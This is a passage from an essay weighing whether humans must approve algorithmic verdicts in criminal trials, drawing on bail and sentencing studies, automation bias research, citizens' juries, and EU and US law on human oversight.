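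The most direct test of overrides supports the blocking argument. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city on the American east coast. Judges who release more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested again, even if they choose carefully. They therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They couldn't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they estimated it from the records of other judges, relying on the fact that cases were assigned more or less at random.

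The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They made good use of information it lacked, and in a survey they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail.

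So a court could allow overrides only by judges who are good at them. It couldn't do this with jurors, who usually serve for one trial and so have no record of how well they override. Jurors may also have less to add than bail judges. A program that has read the whole transcript is missing little of the evidence beyond how the witnesses looked and sounded, and courts discourage jurors from using what they know from outside the trial.

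Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar result in Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac studied a program that the state introduced in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges' departures from its advice varied with the offender's age, job, marital status and race. Most of these departures were lenient, but Black offenders got longer sentences. In a simulation, following the program every time shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending. The judges were therefore blocking what the legislature wanted. Whether sentences were also less just as a result depends on how one weighs prison against crime.

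The best-designed study points the other way. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and his colleagues ran the first randomised trial of such a program. A judge deciding whether to demand cash bail saw the program's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points and did not reduce mistakes. But the program alone would have done worse than the judge, because it would have demanded cash from more people who weren't going to commit a crime. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

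These results are compatible because they come from different places and programs. The Wisconsin program used only age and about eight facts about a person's criminal record, so it isn't surprising that a judge could improve on it. Whether human overrides help depends on how good the machine and the humans are, and nobody knows how good either is at reaching verdicts.

Overrides can also be unfair when the recommendations are good. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a bail reform in Kentucky in which judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, although the program was meant to help. The blocking argument predicts this outcome, though here judges blocked the release of defendants who should have gone home, rather than the imprisonment of killers.

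### When people just agree

If jurors hardly ever overrode the machine, both the blocking argument and the case for asking jurors to adopt its recommendations would lose their force. Psychologists call the tendency to defer to automated systems *automation bias*. People may fail to act because the system gave no warning, or follow its advice despite clear evidence that the advice is wrong.

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human checks rarely give the protection officials promise. London police, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias without removing it. Explanations of a recommendation don't reliably help, since they can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

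Green thinks part of the problem is that governments adopt a program because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. He also thinks the courts' demands are incoherent. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, it upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. There is no reason to have a score that may never change a sentence, but letting it do so raises worries about its accuracy that the judge's discretion doesn't remove.

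Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less worried about deference. They find no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and in Virginia the program's influence fell over time. Green himself reports that American judges often override recommendations to release people. Professional judges may be confident enough to disagree with a program, but jurors are new to the job and might defer more. Researchers could test this with mock juries.

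People can also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. She suggests that the recommendations made mistakes less risky for the judges, who could point to them if a released defendant committed a crime. Jurors face no penalty for a bad verdict, but a recommendation to convict might similarly ease their consciences.

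Green's argument gives only limited support to the blocking argument. He agrees that a human check is often a bad safeguard, but he doesn't conclude that the machine should decide alone. He thinks that if officials don't trust a program enough to use it without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

### Citizens' juries

The same dispute arises when randomly chosen citizens approve laws instead of convictions. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft paper discussed on the blog Equality by Lot, proposes juries of about 500 to 1,000 people. Elected politicians would put forward bills and candidates for public jobs, and a jury would hear the arguments and make the final choice.

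A program could also draft the proposals. Suppose it recommends opening a drug treatment clinic in the district where the clinic would save the most lives, and the jury refuses because its members dislike addicts. Prejudice again seems to have blocked a just outcome.

Adding jurors reduces the role of luck and makes the result more representative of the public, but it doesn't make the result more just. If 55% of the public would support the clinic, a majority vote of twelve random people would approve it only about 53% of the time, while a majority vote of 500 would approve it about 99% of the time. But if 55% of the public were prejudiced against the clinic, the jury of 500 would reject it almost every time.

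Citizens' juries still have a better claim to a veto than trial juries do. The draft paper compares legislation to film-making. Most people can't make a film, but whether a film entertains them is up to them. Similarly, a new park is a good idea partly because local people want it, whereas a man's guilt doesn't depend on what the jurors want. A blocked law can also come back in another form the next year, while an acquittal is usually final.

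The comparison with films fails when a measure mainly affects a minority. The people who need treatment are the clinic's equivalent of a film audience, but they may have few votes on the jury. One commenter on the draft argued that such juries would need constitutional safeguards for minority rights. With those safeguards, a citizens' jury could choose between lawful options, and the blocking argument would give little reason to take that choice away.

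### Does authority come only from people?

Human adoption could be worth requiring even if it made criminal verdicts somewhat less just. A machine holds no office and nobody elected it, so on one view its recommendation has no binding force until somebody with authority accepts it.

This may be true, but it leaves open when people have to accept the machine's authority. Jurors have no natural authority over a stranger either. They get it from a constitution and laws passed long before the trial. A parliament could also decide in advance that a tested program's verdicts will be binding. In 1969, for example, the US government drew birth dates in a lottery to set the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. Congress had authorised a lottery, and no panel had to approve each date.

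The philosopher Ferreira offers some support for this in *Inscrutable processes*. He argues that it can be right to follow guidance without knowing what justifies it, which he calls *mere conformity*. A child who obeys her parents and stays away from a hot stove avoids a burn, whether or not she understands heat. Patients follow doctors in much the same way, and one court sometimes accepts another's conclusion without examining its reasoning. Ferreira denies that someone must always be able to check each piece of guidance.

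But he assumes that the process works and that its aims are worthwhile. His examples also mostly involve people who benefit from the guidance, such as patients who want to get well, whereas a defendant may be sent to prison against his will. To justify a conviction to the defendant, the state would need public evidence that the program is reliable and would have to give him a way to challenge what it did in his case.

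A general law also can't foresee everything, so a parliament that approves a program in 2027 might not approve of what an updated version does in 2035. It could instead approve one version for a few years and require a new vote before any replacement. So if authority has to come from people, they must adopt the system and be able to withdraw it, but they don't have to adopt every verdict.

### Someone to answer for the verdict

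Another reason to require adoption is that somebody should have to answer for a decision to imprison a person, and a program can't resign, apologise or feel ashamed.

Jurors are an odd choice for adopting a machine's recommendation, because they seldom have to account for a verdict. Nobody had to answer for the verdict in the Till case, for example. A judge who accepted the recommendation and published her reasons would be more accountable, because an appeal court could examine them.

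Even so, a human signature can hide who is really responsible. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly mistaken. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said the technology hadn't failed. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had been careless, but their bosses had chosen to use the system.

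The Association of European Administrative Judges' *Ljubljana Statement on AI* (2025) says that humans must stay in charge but that judges "cannot be held liable for IT deficiencies". That is reasonable if the court system gave them the software, but then someone else has to take responsibility for its faults. Ferreira argues that we can hold a program's developers and the organisations that use it to account for the data they trained it on, the aims they set and the role they gave it. A law could make a named minister answer for a verdict program's mistakes, publish its error rates and compensate its victims. Adopting the program by law would therefore assign responsibility at least as well as having jurors adopt its recommendations.

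An individual defendant still needs somebody to turn to when the program has the wrong facts. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Simple formulas could reproduce most of the decisions, but 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate, fitted no good formula. The researchers read a sample of those cases, and every one involved an error in the records, charges from outside the county, or a detail from the hearing that the data didn't contain. They conclude that people must always be available to correct such problems.

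That is a good argument for letting defendants ask a person to review the verdict, but it doesn't show that a person must adopt every verdict before it binds. It also doesn't show that people would treat everyone alike. Different magistrates in the study made the same decision in similar cases only about 55% of the time.

### What the defendant is owed

Some people think a defendant has a right to a human judge, whatever parliament says and however well the program performs. In a UN (2025) report, the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers argues that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. Role-reversibility and recognition respect could both explain such a right. If the state owes each defendant the judgement of an equal, or of a person who feels the weight of convicting him, it can't meet that obligation by passing a general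 law.

This is the best reason for requiring people to adopt individual verdicts, but it has limits. The right belongs to the defendant, so he could presumably give it up, as Hodgson's proposal would let him do. The argument also does little to support a human check on acquittals, because a machine that acquits a defendant hasn't condemned him. And a juror who approves a recommendation without thinking about it hasn't given the defendant the judgement he is owed.

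The right to a human decision doesn't entitle a defendant to a judge biased in his favour. Till's killers could fairly demand that human beings decide their case, but not that the jury be twelve white men from a county that kept its Black majority off juries. A court that expected prejudice could move the trial, choose a more representative jury or give the decision to a judge, and still respect their right.

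Whether a defendant's right to a human judge outweighs the loss depends on the size of the loss. In the invented court, requiring a jury to adopt the machine's convictions increased wrongful acquittals from 40 to between 123 and 154. The additional acquittals would harm the victims of those crimes and anyone the freed offenders hurt later. But between 16 and 27 fewer innocent people would go to prison. Many people would accept that trade even if defendants did not have that right.

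The harder case is a machine so accurate that requiring people to adopt its recommendations would protect almost no innocent defendants but still free many guilty ones. Someone who values role-reversibility for its own sake would keep the requirement, while someone who values human judgement mainly because it protects people would drop it. Nobody has shown that any existing machine is that accurate, so we don't have to choose between these views yet.

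### What the law requires

Current law mostly assumes that a human will decide, but some of the rules are weaker than they sound. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that help courts establish facts or apply the law as high-risk (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025, *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*). It requires people to be able to oversee these systems effectively and to be aware of automation bias, but a 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2027. A recital says that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", but recitals only explain the law and aren't binding. The Act's list of banned practices doesn't include machine verdicts.

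Article 22 of the GDPR limits "solely" automated decisions, and a separate directive places similar limits on the police and other criminal law enforcement agencies. Both let a country authorise automated decisions by law if it provides safeguards. Read literally, Article 22 also doesn't apply if a human plays any part in the decision, so an organisation could avoid it by having somebody sign whatever the program produces. Britain's data protection regulator says such rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement. But Green examined policies that require "meaningful" human involvement and found that none defined it precisely.

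The Ljubljana Statement goes further and says that AI "shall never replace human judges", but it is a professional body's position and has no legal force. Meanwhile, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, CEPEJ, lists 176 digital tools for courts, mostly in Europe, 51 of which it added in 2025. It reports that courts increasingly use large language models for legal research and drafting, and a judge who edits a program's draft is adopting a recommendation.

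American law is strictest about criminal convictions. In *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993), the jurors had received a faulty definition of reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court held that an appeal court can't save such a conviction by deciding that a properly instructed jury would surely have found the defendant guilty. The Sixth Amendment requires the jury in the actual trial to find him guilty by the right standard. If overwhelming evidence can't replace a jury's verdict, an accurate program presumably can't either.

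But the Sixth Amendment protects the accused, not the prosecution. Defendants can give up their right to a jury, usually if the prosecutor and the court agree, and judges can already acquit when the evidence is too weak. A legislature could therefore probably let a machine acquit people without amending the Constitution, but it couldn't let one convict a defendant who wanted a jury.
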